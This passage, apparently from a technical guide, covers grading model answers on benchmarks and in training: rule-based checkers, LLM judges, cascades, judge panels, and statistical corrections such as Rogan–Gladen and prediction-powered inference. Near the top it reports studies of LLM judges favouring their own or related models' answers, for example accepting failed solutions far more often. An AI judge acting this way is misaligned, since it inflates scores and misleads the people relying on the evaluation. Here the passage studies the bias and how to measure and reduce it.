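The simplest precaution is to remove any statement of who wrote the answer. The label experiment supports this directly, at least for creative work. The experiment is also a reason to grade in a new conversation, because an answer from earlier in the same conversation is already marked as the judge's own.

All eight judges in the medical study favoured their own answers even when the answers were unnamed, so hiding names is not enough. Removing differences in style may also help. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. However, rewriting a technical answer could change its content. Showing the judge only the final answer and its unit avoids that risk and still removes most of the style.

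Another option is to use a judge from a different model family. A different model from the same company is not a safe substitute. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to accept a failed solution from gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, as one from an unrelated model. When gpt-oss-120b judged GPT-5's failed solutions, it was 9 times as likely to accept them as those from an unrelated model. If a benchmark compares models from every major developer, any judge will be related to some of them, but the evaluator can use a second judge for those models, or use a panel of judges.

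Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges, each from a different model family. The panel decided by majority vote, so it could not correct mistakes that most of its members shared. On LiveCodeBench, the panel reduced the ratio for GPT-5's failures from 20.15 to 4.18 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, where the ratios were already low, none of the reductions was statistically significant.

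There is less consistent evidence that asking the judge to reason before its verdict helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it substantially reduced harmful self-preference, especially in models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results after controlling for poor judgment. The remaining self-preference was lower with reasoning in nine of ten comparisons on MMLU and MBPP+, but on MATH-500 it rose for three of five judges, including from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B. On IFEval, more reasoning effort did not reduce the ratio for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

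An evaluator who has to use a related judge can measure the effect by collecting wrong answers from the judge's own model and from other models of similar ability, preferably to the same questions, and comparing how often the judge accepts each. A much weaker model makes a poor comparison because its mistakes are easier to spot. Repeating the test with correct answers shows whether the judge rejects other models' work more often than its own.

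The control needs about 140 wrong answers from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-acceptance rates of 5% and 15%. For rates of 2% and 4%, it needs about 1,100 from each. A strong model may not make that many mistakes on a whole benchmark, but the judge then has few wrong answers to accept, so self-preference can add little to the model's score.

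## Combining rules and judges in one pipeline

Pipelines that use both rules and an LLM judge are usually cascades. The rules run first because they rarely pass a wrong answer, and they accept every answer they can match to the key. The judge, which also has the key, then decides the rest.

Running the rule-based checkers before the judge keeps costs down, since running a few lines of code is far cheaper than running a large model. It also limits the effects of the judge's inconsistency, and of any bias towards its own model's answers, to the answers that reach it.

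### The falling-ball responses in the cascade

Suppose the question sets g to 9.81 m/s² but doesn't specify the form or unit of the answer. The answer key is 4.85 m/s, with a tolerance of 1%. The judge is instructed to accept a correct number without a unit and to reject any value outside the tolerance.

| Response | What the rules find | Settled by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2gh)^(1/2) | Difference from √(2gh) simplifies to zero | Symbolic checker | Accept |
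| 4.85 m/s | Same number and unit | Numerical checker | Accept |
| 17.5 km/h | 4.861 m/s, 0.2% too high | Numerical checker | Accept |
| 485 cm/s | 4.85 m/s | Numerical checker | Accept |
| 4.90 m/s | 1.03% too high | Judge | Reject |
| 4.85 | No unit to compare | Judge | Accept |
| 4.85 m/s² | Wrong dimensions | Judge | Reject |
| "about 5 m/s" | 3.1% too high | Judge | Reject |

The last four results are what the instructions imply, and a real judge may not follow them every time.

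The rules only just reject 4.90 m/s, because a 1% band around 4.85 ends at 4.8985. If the author had stored the unrounded value, 4.8522, the band would reach 4.9007 and the rules would accept an answer that used the wrong g. The judge would not catch the error, because this kind of cascade does not send accepted answers to the judge.

### How well each stage performs

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested both stages on models' answers to problems from four mathematics training sets. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. A judge that makes the same mistake as GPT-4o is therefore scored as correct.

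On answers from a strong reasoning model, all three rule-based checkers had precision of about 99% or more. Average recall ranged from 86% for the simple string matcher to 93% for Math-Verify, but on the hardest of the four sets recall fell to between 78% and 88%. Recall was also lower on answers from reasoning models than on those from weaker models, apparently because strong models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. On general science questions, Math-Verify recognised only 47% of correct answers.

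The judges then graded the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, of which about 17% were correct. A general 7-billion-parameter reasoning model recovered 59% of those correct answers, with a precision of 79%. A smaller model trained for the task, called general-verifier, recovered 86% with a precision of 90%. These figures imply that the two judges accepted roughly 3% and 2% of the wrong answers, respectively.

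The table compares each judge alone with the same judge placed after Math-Verify. Math-Verify by itself had a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 92.9%. The figures are averages over the four sets.

| Judge | Precision alone | Recall alone | Precision in cascade | Recall in cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 1.5B | 97.5% | 76.1% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| General model, 7B | 98.4% | 92.1% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
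| general-verifier, 1.5B | 99.1% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |

The cascade had higher recall than either the rules or the judge alone in every case. Recall improved most with the smallest general model, because it had often rejected straightforward matches after reasoning about them, and the rules now handle those matches.

In other subjects and on harder problems, the judge accounts for a much larger share of the accepted answers. In StudyBench, the physics benchmark whose judge prompt appeared earlier, Chen and colleagues counted 6,720 verdicts on one model's answers to olympiad problems. The rules accepted 739 answers, and the judge accepted 1,753 of the remaining 5,981. The model therefore scored 11% by the rules alone and 37% with the judge. If the judge accepted 5% of the wrong answers it saw, roughly 200 of its 1,753 acceptances would be mistakes.

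Snopov and Magai (2026) report similar proportions in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*. They gave 133 research-level problems to 15 models, with and without access to SageMath, a computer algebra system. A SymPy comparison accepted 39.2% of the 3,990 answers. A panel of three judges examined the rest and accepted 747 of them, or 30.8%.

### TinyV's audit and its small judge

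*TinyV* describes the largest of these audits of rejected answers. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, and a rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the expected format. Two language models then regraded the rejected answers, and both marked about 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. Differences in wording caused the most wrongful rejections, followed by formatting and notation.

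The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers. It is not the checker's false-rejection rate, which also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepted. If the checker had accepted 700,000 correct answers, for example, its false-rejection rate would be 87,000 out of 787,000, or 11%. The paper's abstract makes this unclear by describing the 38.5% as a share of all model-generated responses.

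One pipeline adds a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM judge, which it consults only when the rules reject an answer. The judge takes the question, the reference answer and the submitted answer as input, and outputs "True" or "False". It was trained on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers. Adding the judge to the training reward raised the average benchmark scores of two models by 2.6 and 2.8 points compared with the rules alone, and increased training time by 6%. Most of that gain came from a set of 250 questions chosen because their answers are hard to check, where the two models improved by 10.0 and 6.4 points. On the other three benchmarks, the changes ranged from −1.2 to +4.8 points.

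Gupta and Joshi point out that the small model's false-acceptance rate is unreported. The audit therefore shows how many correct answers there are to recover, but not how many wrong answers the judge accepts.

### When the judge helps and when it does harm

Let R₁ and F₁ be the recall and false-acceptance rate of the rules, and let R₂ and F₂ be those of the judge on the answers that the rules reject. An answer passes if either grader accepts it, so

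combined recall = R₁ + (1 − R₁) × R₂

combined false-acceptance rate = F₁ + (1 − F₁) × F₂

Adding a judge can raise both rates but can't lower either. The judge's own rates must be measured on the answers that the rules rejected, because these are harder than average. The 7-billion-parameter judge above had a recall of 92% on all answers but only 59% on those.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are correct. The rules have a recall of 86% and a false-acceptance rate of 1%, which leaves 42 correct answers and 693 wrong ones for the judge. The judge has a recall of 59% and, for illustration, a false-acceptance rate of 5%.

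| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 258 | 7 | 26.5% |
| Added by the judge | 25 | 35 | |
| Cascade | 283 | 42 | 32.5% |

The true score is 30%, so adding the judge turns a 3.5-point underestimate into a 2.5-point overestimate. Youden's J rises from 0.85 to 0.88, which makes the cascade slightly better at telling models apart. But wrong verdicts rise from 49 to 59, and the precision of the accepted answers falls from 97% to 87%. The judge therefore helps a little with ranking models but does harm when each verdict needs to be right.

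The judge raises J if (1 − R₁) × R₂ is greater than (1 − F₁) × F₂. With the rules in this example, a judge with 59% recall raises J if its false-acceptance rate is below 8.3%. That limit would be 3.0% if the rules had 95% recall, and about 32% if they had Math-Verify's 47% recall on general science. This supports the advice in *From Accuracy to Robustness* to use rules alone where they have both high precision and high recall, and to add a judge where they don't.

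The judge reduces the total number of wrong verdicts only if it accepts more correct answers than wrong ones from those already rejected. This also depends on the share of rejected answers that are correct. For a judge with 59% recall, the limits are as follows.

| Source of the rejected answers | Share that are correct | Highest false-acceptance rate at which the judge reduces errors |
|---|---|---|
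| Worked example | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| *From Accuracy to Robustness* | 17% | 12% |
| Chen and colleagues | 29% | 24% |
| Snopov and Magai | 31% | 26% |
| *TinyV* | 38.5% | 37% |

The last three shares rely on language models' verdicts, so they may be too high or too low. Even so, a judge would have to be quite lenient to do harm in those settings. The judge in the worked example does harm because the rules are already good and most of the answers are wrong.

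The same cascade can therefore improve the grading of a strong model and worsen that of a weak one. In the worked example, the judge's gains and losses balance when 37.5% of the answers are correct. A model with a true score of 10% would get 9.5% from the rules alone and 14.8% from the cascade, and nearly all of the increase would come from accepting wrong answers. A model with a true score of 90% would get 77.5% from the rules and 85.4% from the cascade.

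### Which answers the judge should see

The usual cascade sends the judge every answer that the rules couldn't compare with the key. It also sends answers that the rules rejected because of a real difference from the key, such as 4.85 m/s², which has the wrong dimensions. The judge can therefore overturn a correct rejection.

A checker that reports real differences separately can reject those answers outright. If the rules in the worked example could reject 80% of the 693 wrong answers outright, the judge would grade only 139 of them and wrongly accept 7 instead of 35. The cascade would then make 31 mistakes instead of 59. For the falling ball, the rules could reject 4.90 m/s, 4.85 m/s² and "about 5 m/s", so the judge would grade only the 4.85 given without a unit.

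If the checker's rejection is final, an answer it misreads is not checked again. For example, a parser that reads 4.85 m s⁻¹ as "per millisecond" would reject a correct answer. Final rejections are safest when the checker has used the whole answer and the answer's notation has only one reading.

Running the judge first and sending its rejections to the rules would not change the result, provided the judge's verdicts stayed the same, because an answer would still pass if either grader accepted it. But the judge would have to grade all 1,000 answers instead of 735.

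The judge can instead review the answers that the rules accept, so that an answer passes only if both accept it. This can catch an unfactorised answer that a symbolic checker has passed, or a number that falls within a wide tolerance by luck. It makes little sense when the rules are strict. In the worked example, a judge that wrongly rejected 3% of the 258 correct answers would lose about 8 of them and remove at most 7 wrong ones.

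### Panels of judges

A majority vote among several judges should remove mistakes that only one of them makes. Snopov and Magai used a panel of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 97.2% of its verdicts were unanimous. All three were also among the models under test, so a judge sometimes graded its own model's answer, but that answer could pass only if at least one other judge accepted it.

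The panel's verdicts accounted for between 23% and 44% of each model's credited solutions, so Snopov and Magai warn that small gaps between models are fragile. With access to SageMath, the four best systems solved between 97 and 100 of the 133 problems, and a few different verdicts could reorder them.

Near-unanimous votes would be strong evidence if the judges made mistakes independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested that assumption with nine models from seven families. In the main experiment, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority choice of 100 people.

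To measure how far the judges' errors overlapped, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if ρ is 0, and as only one if ρ is 1. The measured ρ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

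The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Asking the judges to reason first slightly reduced the effective number of votes, to 1.94. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

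Some of this may reflect the task. People often disagree about what a sentence implies, so a "wrong" label may be a reasonable minority reading. But Kohli again found about two effective votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choices are fixed in advance. The best judge scored 95.5% there and the panel 92.7%. None of these tests involved matching a technical answer with a key, so the exact figures may not apply to that task.

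A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops and estimated that they amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The results probably differ because a majority vote lets weaker judges outvote one outstanding judge but helps when several are about equally good. To find out which case applies, an evaluator has to test the judges on answers with known grades.

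The two studies also differ on how much it helps to mix model families. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped much more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, with correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different companies. Mixing families is still a sensible precaution against self-preference, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors.

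In the worked example, a panel of three judges could replace the single judge, each with the same 59% recall and 5% false-acceptance rate. The last row below uses Kohli's correlation and the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for correlated yes-or-no outcomes.

| Judge stage | Correct answers recovered, out of 42 | Wrong answers admitted, out of 693 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 25 | 35 |
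| Majority of three, independent errors | 27 | 5 |
| Majority of three, correlated errors | 25 | 27 |

The panel costs three times as much as one judge. It would remove most of the false acceptances if the judges' errors were independent, but it removes fewer than a quarter of them when the errors are correlated.

### Leaving answers undecided

Disagreements within a panel can also show which answers a person should review. Under the same assumptions, the three correlated judges would disagree on about 79 of the 735 answers they saw, and 19 of those 79 would be correct. If people graded the 79 without error, the pipeline would make about 24 mistakes, compared with 49 for the rules alone and 59 for the cascade with one judge. If nobody could review them, the evaluator could leave them undecided and report the score as a range, from about 29% to 37%.

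A single judge's confidence can be used to decide which cases to pass to a person, if that confidence is a good guide to the judge's accuracy. Kohli describes a 2025 method that does this, Trust or Escalate, which has provable guarantees about how often the judge's verdicts will match human ones.

All three judges agree on most of the remaining 24 mistakes, so reviewing only the disagreements would miss them. The other 7 are wrong answers that the rules accepted. People therefore also need to check a random sample of the settled answers, including some that never reached a judge. Snopov and Magai inspected 30% of the answers that went to their panel, about 730 in all, and used the human verdict for each. They would have read about 70 if they had reviewed only the split votes.

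## Measuring the grader's errors and correcting the score

A grader's error rates depend on the answer keys and on how the tested models write, so rates from another project are only a rough guide for a new benchmark. An evaluator can test a grader on constructed answers, which a script generates so that the correct verdict is known, and on real responses that people have marked. Constructed answers are easy to produce and good at exposing bugs, but the evaluator needs the marked responses to correct a score, because only they show how often those bugs cause wrong verdicts on real responses.

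### Constructed answers

The script starts from an answer key and changes it. Some changes keep the meaning, so any rejection is a mistake. Others make the answer wrong, so any acceptance is a mistake. Nobody has to mark the results. For the falling-ball question, whose key is √(2gh) or 4.85 m/s, the tests could include these:

| Constructed answer | Change to the key | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
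| `\sqrt{2gh}.` | Full stop added | Accept |
| `\sqrt{2hg}` | Factors reordered | Accept |
| 4850 mm/s | Unit converted | Accept |
| `\sqrt{gh}` | Factor of 2 dropped | Reject |
| 4.58 m/s | Digits swapped | Reject |
| 4.85 m | Unit replaced | Reject |
| Nothing | Answer deleted | Reject |

The same script can then run on every key in the benchmark. It needs to avoid changes that leave the answer correct, such as swapping the digits of 44 or flipping the sign of 0.

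### The September 2026 audit

The largest published test of this kind is Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails*. Xin took 4,990 answer keys, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from GSM8K, MATH and a third collection, Big-Math. A script applied 43 transformations to them. Some preserved the meaning, some made the answer wrong, and some, such as adding a box or a unit, produced answers that a checker might reasonably accept or reject. Four checker configurations returned 307,420 results in total:

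- a text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project
- a cascade that compares text, then numbers, then formulas in SymPy
- Math-Verify, set to extract only LaTeX
- Math-Verify, set to extract only plain expressions such as 1/2

Hugging Face had earlier reported that a standard checker accepted about 94% of its own answer keys, and blamed LaTeX parsing for the rejections. In Xin's results above, that figure ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% depending on the checker.

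Those percentages cover only the kinds of rewrite that each checker is meant to handle. This is a fair way to score each checker, but it means that the percentages are not all based on the same rewrites. The text normaliser's 95.2% excludes sets and unreduced fractions, and the normaliser rejected every rewrite of both kinds. The third column below adds the excluded rewrites back, using Xin's counts.

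| Checker | Accepted, claimed kinds only | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser | 95.2% | 87.0% | 0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 53.8% | 41.7% | 0% |

The text normaliser and the cascade perform almost equally well on the full set, but all of the normaliser's failures are rejections, while all of the cascade's are crashes or timeouts.

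Xin counts crashes separately from rejections, which matters most for wrong answers. If the script recorded crashes as rejections, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would have a false-acceptance rate of zero, even though it had judged none of them.

In Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, 93% of failures involved spaces and punctuation, compared with 74.1% in the plain setting. A new line or full stop at the end of a formula could cause a rejection. The LaTeX setting mostly handled the harder mathematics well. It accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions, although it rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets. If trimming stray characters fixed every spaces-and-punctuation failure, the LaTeX setting's acceptance rate would rise from 79.9% to 98.6%.

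Some of these failures may come from how the test code passed answers to the library. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, which covers an earlier version than the one Xin tested, the LaTeX extractor reads a formula only inside a marker such as dollar signs or `\boxed{}`. Xin's paper prints its examples as bare LaTeX and doesn't state whether the code added markers. It probably did, since the extractor could hardly have accepted 79.9% of the rewrites without them. But single dollar signs work only within one line. If the code put them around an answer that already ended in a new line, the closing dollar sign would have landed on the next line and the marker would have failed. A model that starts a new line only after the closing dollar sign doesn't cause this problem.

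The 53.8% figure for the plain setting is harder to defend, and is better evidence that configuration matters than that Math-Verify is a poor checker. The paper's examples test that setting on answer keys written in LaTeX, for which Hugging Face recommends the LaTeX extractor. For models' responses, the documentation recommends using both extractors together and describes this as the default. Xin calls LaTeX alone the default and did not test the combination. The plain setting also rejected exactly half of the rewrites involving spaces and punctuation (7,852 of 15,704), which suggests that certain edits failed regardless of the formula.

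The wrong answers exposed a different fault. When Xin changed whole-number keys by 1, three of the checkers rejected every altered answer. The cascade rejected all 1,081 with keys below 10,000 but accepted all 206 with keys of 10,000 or more, because its tolerance is one part in 10,000. Its average false-acceptance rate of 16.0% therefore depends on the mix of keys, and the rate for off-by-one errors on another benchmark could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

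That is also why none of these percentages can be used to correct a benchmark score. Math-Verify's recall is 79.9% here but about 93% on real answers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, presumably because models usually write the awkward variants less often than Xin's script did.

### Marking real responses by hand

To measure the grader's error rates, people have to mark a random sample of real responses, including both answers the grader accepted and answers it rejected. Checking only the rejected answers, as the TinyV audit did, cannot reveal false acceptances. The markers should not see the grader's verdicts, which could sway them.

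Measuring a grader should produce two error rates rather than one accuracy figure. Suppose two graders mark 1,000 answers from a model, of which 812 are correct.

| | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 114 | 8 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 | 108 |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reported score | 70.0% | 91.2% |

The graders are equally accurate, but their reported scores differ by 21 points, and neither is close to 81.2%.

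A simple random sample of 200 of these responses would contain about 162 correct answers and 38 wrong ones. The 95% margin of error for a recall R, measured on m correct answers, is roughly

1.96 × √(R(1 − R)/m)

With a recall of 0.86 measured on 162 correct answers, the 95% margin of error is 5.3 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 514 correct answers, or about 630 responses in total. The estimate for wrong answers is even less certain because the sample has only 38 of them. If the grader accepted none of these, its false-acceptance rate could still be as high as about 8%.

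An evaluator may prefer to mark 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers, because mistakes are concentrated among the rejected ones. The counts then need reweighting, because rejected answers make up half of the sample but only 30% of the responses. With the strict grader, nearly all of the 100 accepted answers and about 38 of the 100 rejected ones would be correct. Pooling the two groups gives a recall of 100/138, or 72%, which is far too low. Scaling each group to its real size gives 700 correct answers among those accepted and 114 among those rejected, for a recall of 700/814, or 86%.

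### Agreement between markers

The markers can be wrong too, so at least two people should independently mark some of the same responses and settle their disagreements by a rule fixed beforehand. Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected score introduced earlier, is the usual measure of their agreement. If two people agree on 190 of 200 answers and each marks 81% as correct, they would agree on about 69% by chance, so kappa is 0.84.

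The same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90 if each had marked half of the answers correct. Collot and colleagues warn that kappa can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if a grader does well on that class, so it is best to publish the table of counts alongside kappa. The GPT-4o labels in *From Accuracy to Robustness* reached a kappa of 0.93 against human markers.

Many researchers also find high agreement between an LLM judge and people, then treat the judge's scores as if people had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated this practice. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that does not exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because when a judge has little random error, even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant. For right-or-wrong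 verdicts, the risk did not peak in this way, but it remained.

### The correction formula

The first section showed that a reported score equals the false-acceptance rate plus Youden's J times the true score. Rearranging that equation recovers the true score. With specificity, the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects, in place of the false-acceptance rate, it becomes

true score = (reported score + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

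Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. For the strict grader, with a reported score of 70%, a recall of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.99, it gives

(0.70 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.69 / 0.85 = 81.2%

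The corrected score is less certain than the reported one, because recall and specificity are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[ s(1 − s)/n + t² × R(1 − R)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × S(1 − S)/m₀ ] / J²

Here, s is the reported score on n responses, t is the corrected score, R is the recall measured on m₁ correct answers, and S is the specificity measured on m₀ wrong ones. If the evaluator marks a separate random sample of 200 responses and finds 162 correct and 38 wrong, the three terms in the bracket are 0.00021, 0.00049 and 0.00001. Dividing their sum by 0.85² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.1 points, so the 95% margin is ±6.1 points. The reported score had a smaller margin, ±2.8 points, but it was centered on the wrong value.

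Most of that uncertainty comes from the recall, so marking more correct answers helps more than marking more wrong ones. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels between the two, starting from a pilot of about ten answers of each kind. In this example, the rule would assign about 179 of the 200 labels to correct answers, for a margin of ±6.0 points, compared with ±7.3 for an equal split. A random sample is already close to the best division here because most of the answers are correct.

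The formula also requires a grader that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. As J approaches zero, dividing by it magnifies small errors. The result can even fall below 0% or above 100%, in which case Lee and colleagues set it to the nearer limit.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes another failure, in which a judge looking for mistakes by AI agents handling transactions reported none in one batch, although it was known to miss most kinds of mistake. Dividing zero by the judge's recall still gives zero, so only human checks could show how many mistakes there were. The same study warns against using recall measured on single quantities to correct a score that counts whole problems. If recall is 0.86 per quantity and the grader's errors are independent, a fully correct solution to a problem with three quantities passes only 0.86³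 of the time, or 64%.

### Prediction-powered inference

With these numbers, the formula estimates the true score less precisely (±6.1 points) than the 200 human-marked responses do on their own (±5.4 points). This is because the formula uses the human marks only to estimate the grader's error rates and discards the direct evidence they provide about the score.

Lee and colleagues worked out that, if recall and specificity are equal and the grader can mark unlimited responses, the corrected score is more precise than human marks alone only if both are above about 85%. Even then, the advantage disappears when the true score is close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was good enough for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

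Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the human marks more fully. It measures the average gap between human and automated scores on the marked sample, then adds that gap to the automated score on the remaining responses:

corrected score = grader's score on the rest + (human score − grader's score) on the sample

If people accept 162 of the 200 sampled answers and the grader accepts 140, the gap is 11 points, and a reported score of 70% becomes 81%. The method doesn't need separate estimates of recall and specificity. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight that increases with how well the grader's verdicts predict people's.

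*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the older formula in large samples. The last two rows below are calculated from the paper's variance formulas, for 200 marked responses and 1,000 others scored only by the grader.

| Method | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| Human marks alone | ±5.4 |
| Correction formula | ±6.1 |
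| PPI | ±5.3 |
| PPI++ | ±4.1 |

PPI++ uses a weight of 0.52 here. Its margin of error is as narrow as that from about 356 human marks alone, so using the grader is equivalent to adding about 156 human marks. The gain would be smaller if the grader's verdicts correlated less closely with the human ones. Arawjo suggests that the correction is worthwhile if the squared correlation between human and automated scores is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The strict grader's squared correlation is 0.53. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

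PPI's greater precision depends on a stricter assumption, that the marked responses are a random sample of the responses the evaluator wants to score. Suppose the marks come from an older, harder set on which only half the answers were correct. The strict grader would have reported 43.5% on that set, which is 6.5 points too low. Adding those 6.5 points to 70% gives 76.5%, nearly 5 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 81.2%, because it requires only that the grader's recall and specificity be the same on both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

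So PPI++ is better when the evaluator can mark a fresh random sample, and the older formula is safer when the marks come from somewhere else. The sample must also be fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most versions of PPI assume earlier results did not influence which items people marked next, and it develops a method for cases where they did.

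All of these margins treat the responses as independent, which they are not if a model answers each question several times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a similar problem, because GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were alike, and many pairs concerned the same scientific paper. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study calculated the margin for the corrected result by drawing whole papers at random, instead of single pairs, and repeating the calculation 10,000 times with varying error rates. For a benchmark, the equivalent is to draw whole questions, each with all of its attempts.

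### When a grader reverses a ranking

Every method so far corrects one model's score. Comparing models is riskier, because a grader may grade one model's answers more accurately than another's. Suppose the grader's specificity is 0.99 for both models below.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 80% | 76% |
| Grader's recall | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Reported score | 69.0% | 72.4% |

Model A is 4 points better but appears 3.4 points worse. A difference in format alone can cause this reversal, as with the two Qwen3 models whose ranking depended on the scorer.

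Correcting each score with that model's own recall restores 80% and 76%. To reduce marking, an evaluator might instead estimate a single recall for both models, say 0.905, which would give corrected scores of 76.0% and 79.8%. The order would still be wrong, and the gap would grow from 3.4 to 3.8 points. Dividing by J enlarges any difference between the reported scores, including one caused by the grader's errors.

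Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such reversals in real data. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions, which have known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's score minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
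| Judge's raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error and gave an interval that excluded the true difference. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval became too wide to be useful, even with twice as many marked answers. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated the difference threefold.

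Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J for every model and the difference in J between models, each with a confidence interval. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the models should not share error rates. Sharing them can still mislead when the interval includes zero. In the mathematics results, the judge's J did not differ significantly between the two models, but the shared correction still produced a clear difference between them where there was almost none.

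These judges were much worse than a good rule-based checker with an answer key, so reversals this large should be rare in technical grading. But a modest difference in recall is enough to cause a small one. When two models are a few points apart, the evaluator should mark a sample of answers from each, preferably to the same questions.

### What to disclose about the grader

Few benchmark papers give readers enough information to make such corrections. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 such papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, have proposed guidelines under which evaluators would report confidence intervals and take steps to reduce the errors of LLM judges.

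Readers first need to know which grader produced the score. Xin recommends stating its name, version, extraction settings and runtime. For an LLM judge, the report should also give the prompt and exact model version. Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the share of responses on which the grader reached no verdict, and both error rates, measured on the tested model's own outputs. If the grader is a cascade, the rates should describe the whole pipeline, because rates for individual stages do not show which answers pass from one stage to the next.

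Fiedler asks evaluators who report a corrected score to state the correction method, how many responses people marked, whether the models shared those responses, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. Evaluators should report the raw score beside the corrected one. Publishing every response with its verdict takes little effort and lets others regrade the answers if they find a fault in the grader or the key.

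For the strict grader, most of this fits into a short note:

- The checker accepted 700 of 1,000 responses and reached a verdict on all of them.
- Two people marked another 200 responses, drawn at random, without seeing the checker's verdicts. They agreed on 190 and settled the other 10 by discussion.
- The checker accepted 140 of the 162 correct answers and none of the 38 wrong ones.
- The raw score is 70%. The corrected score, using PPI++, is 81%, with a 95% margin of about 4 points that covers the sampling of both sets of responses but not mistakes by the markers.

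## Using the grader as a training reward

A grading error on a benchmark distorts the score but leaves the answers unchanged, so an evaluator can correct the score later. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from each of the grader's verdicts, so an error can change its later answers. Most of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed are training experiments.

### From verdicts to training

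A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers, often eight.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
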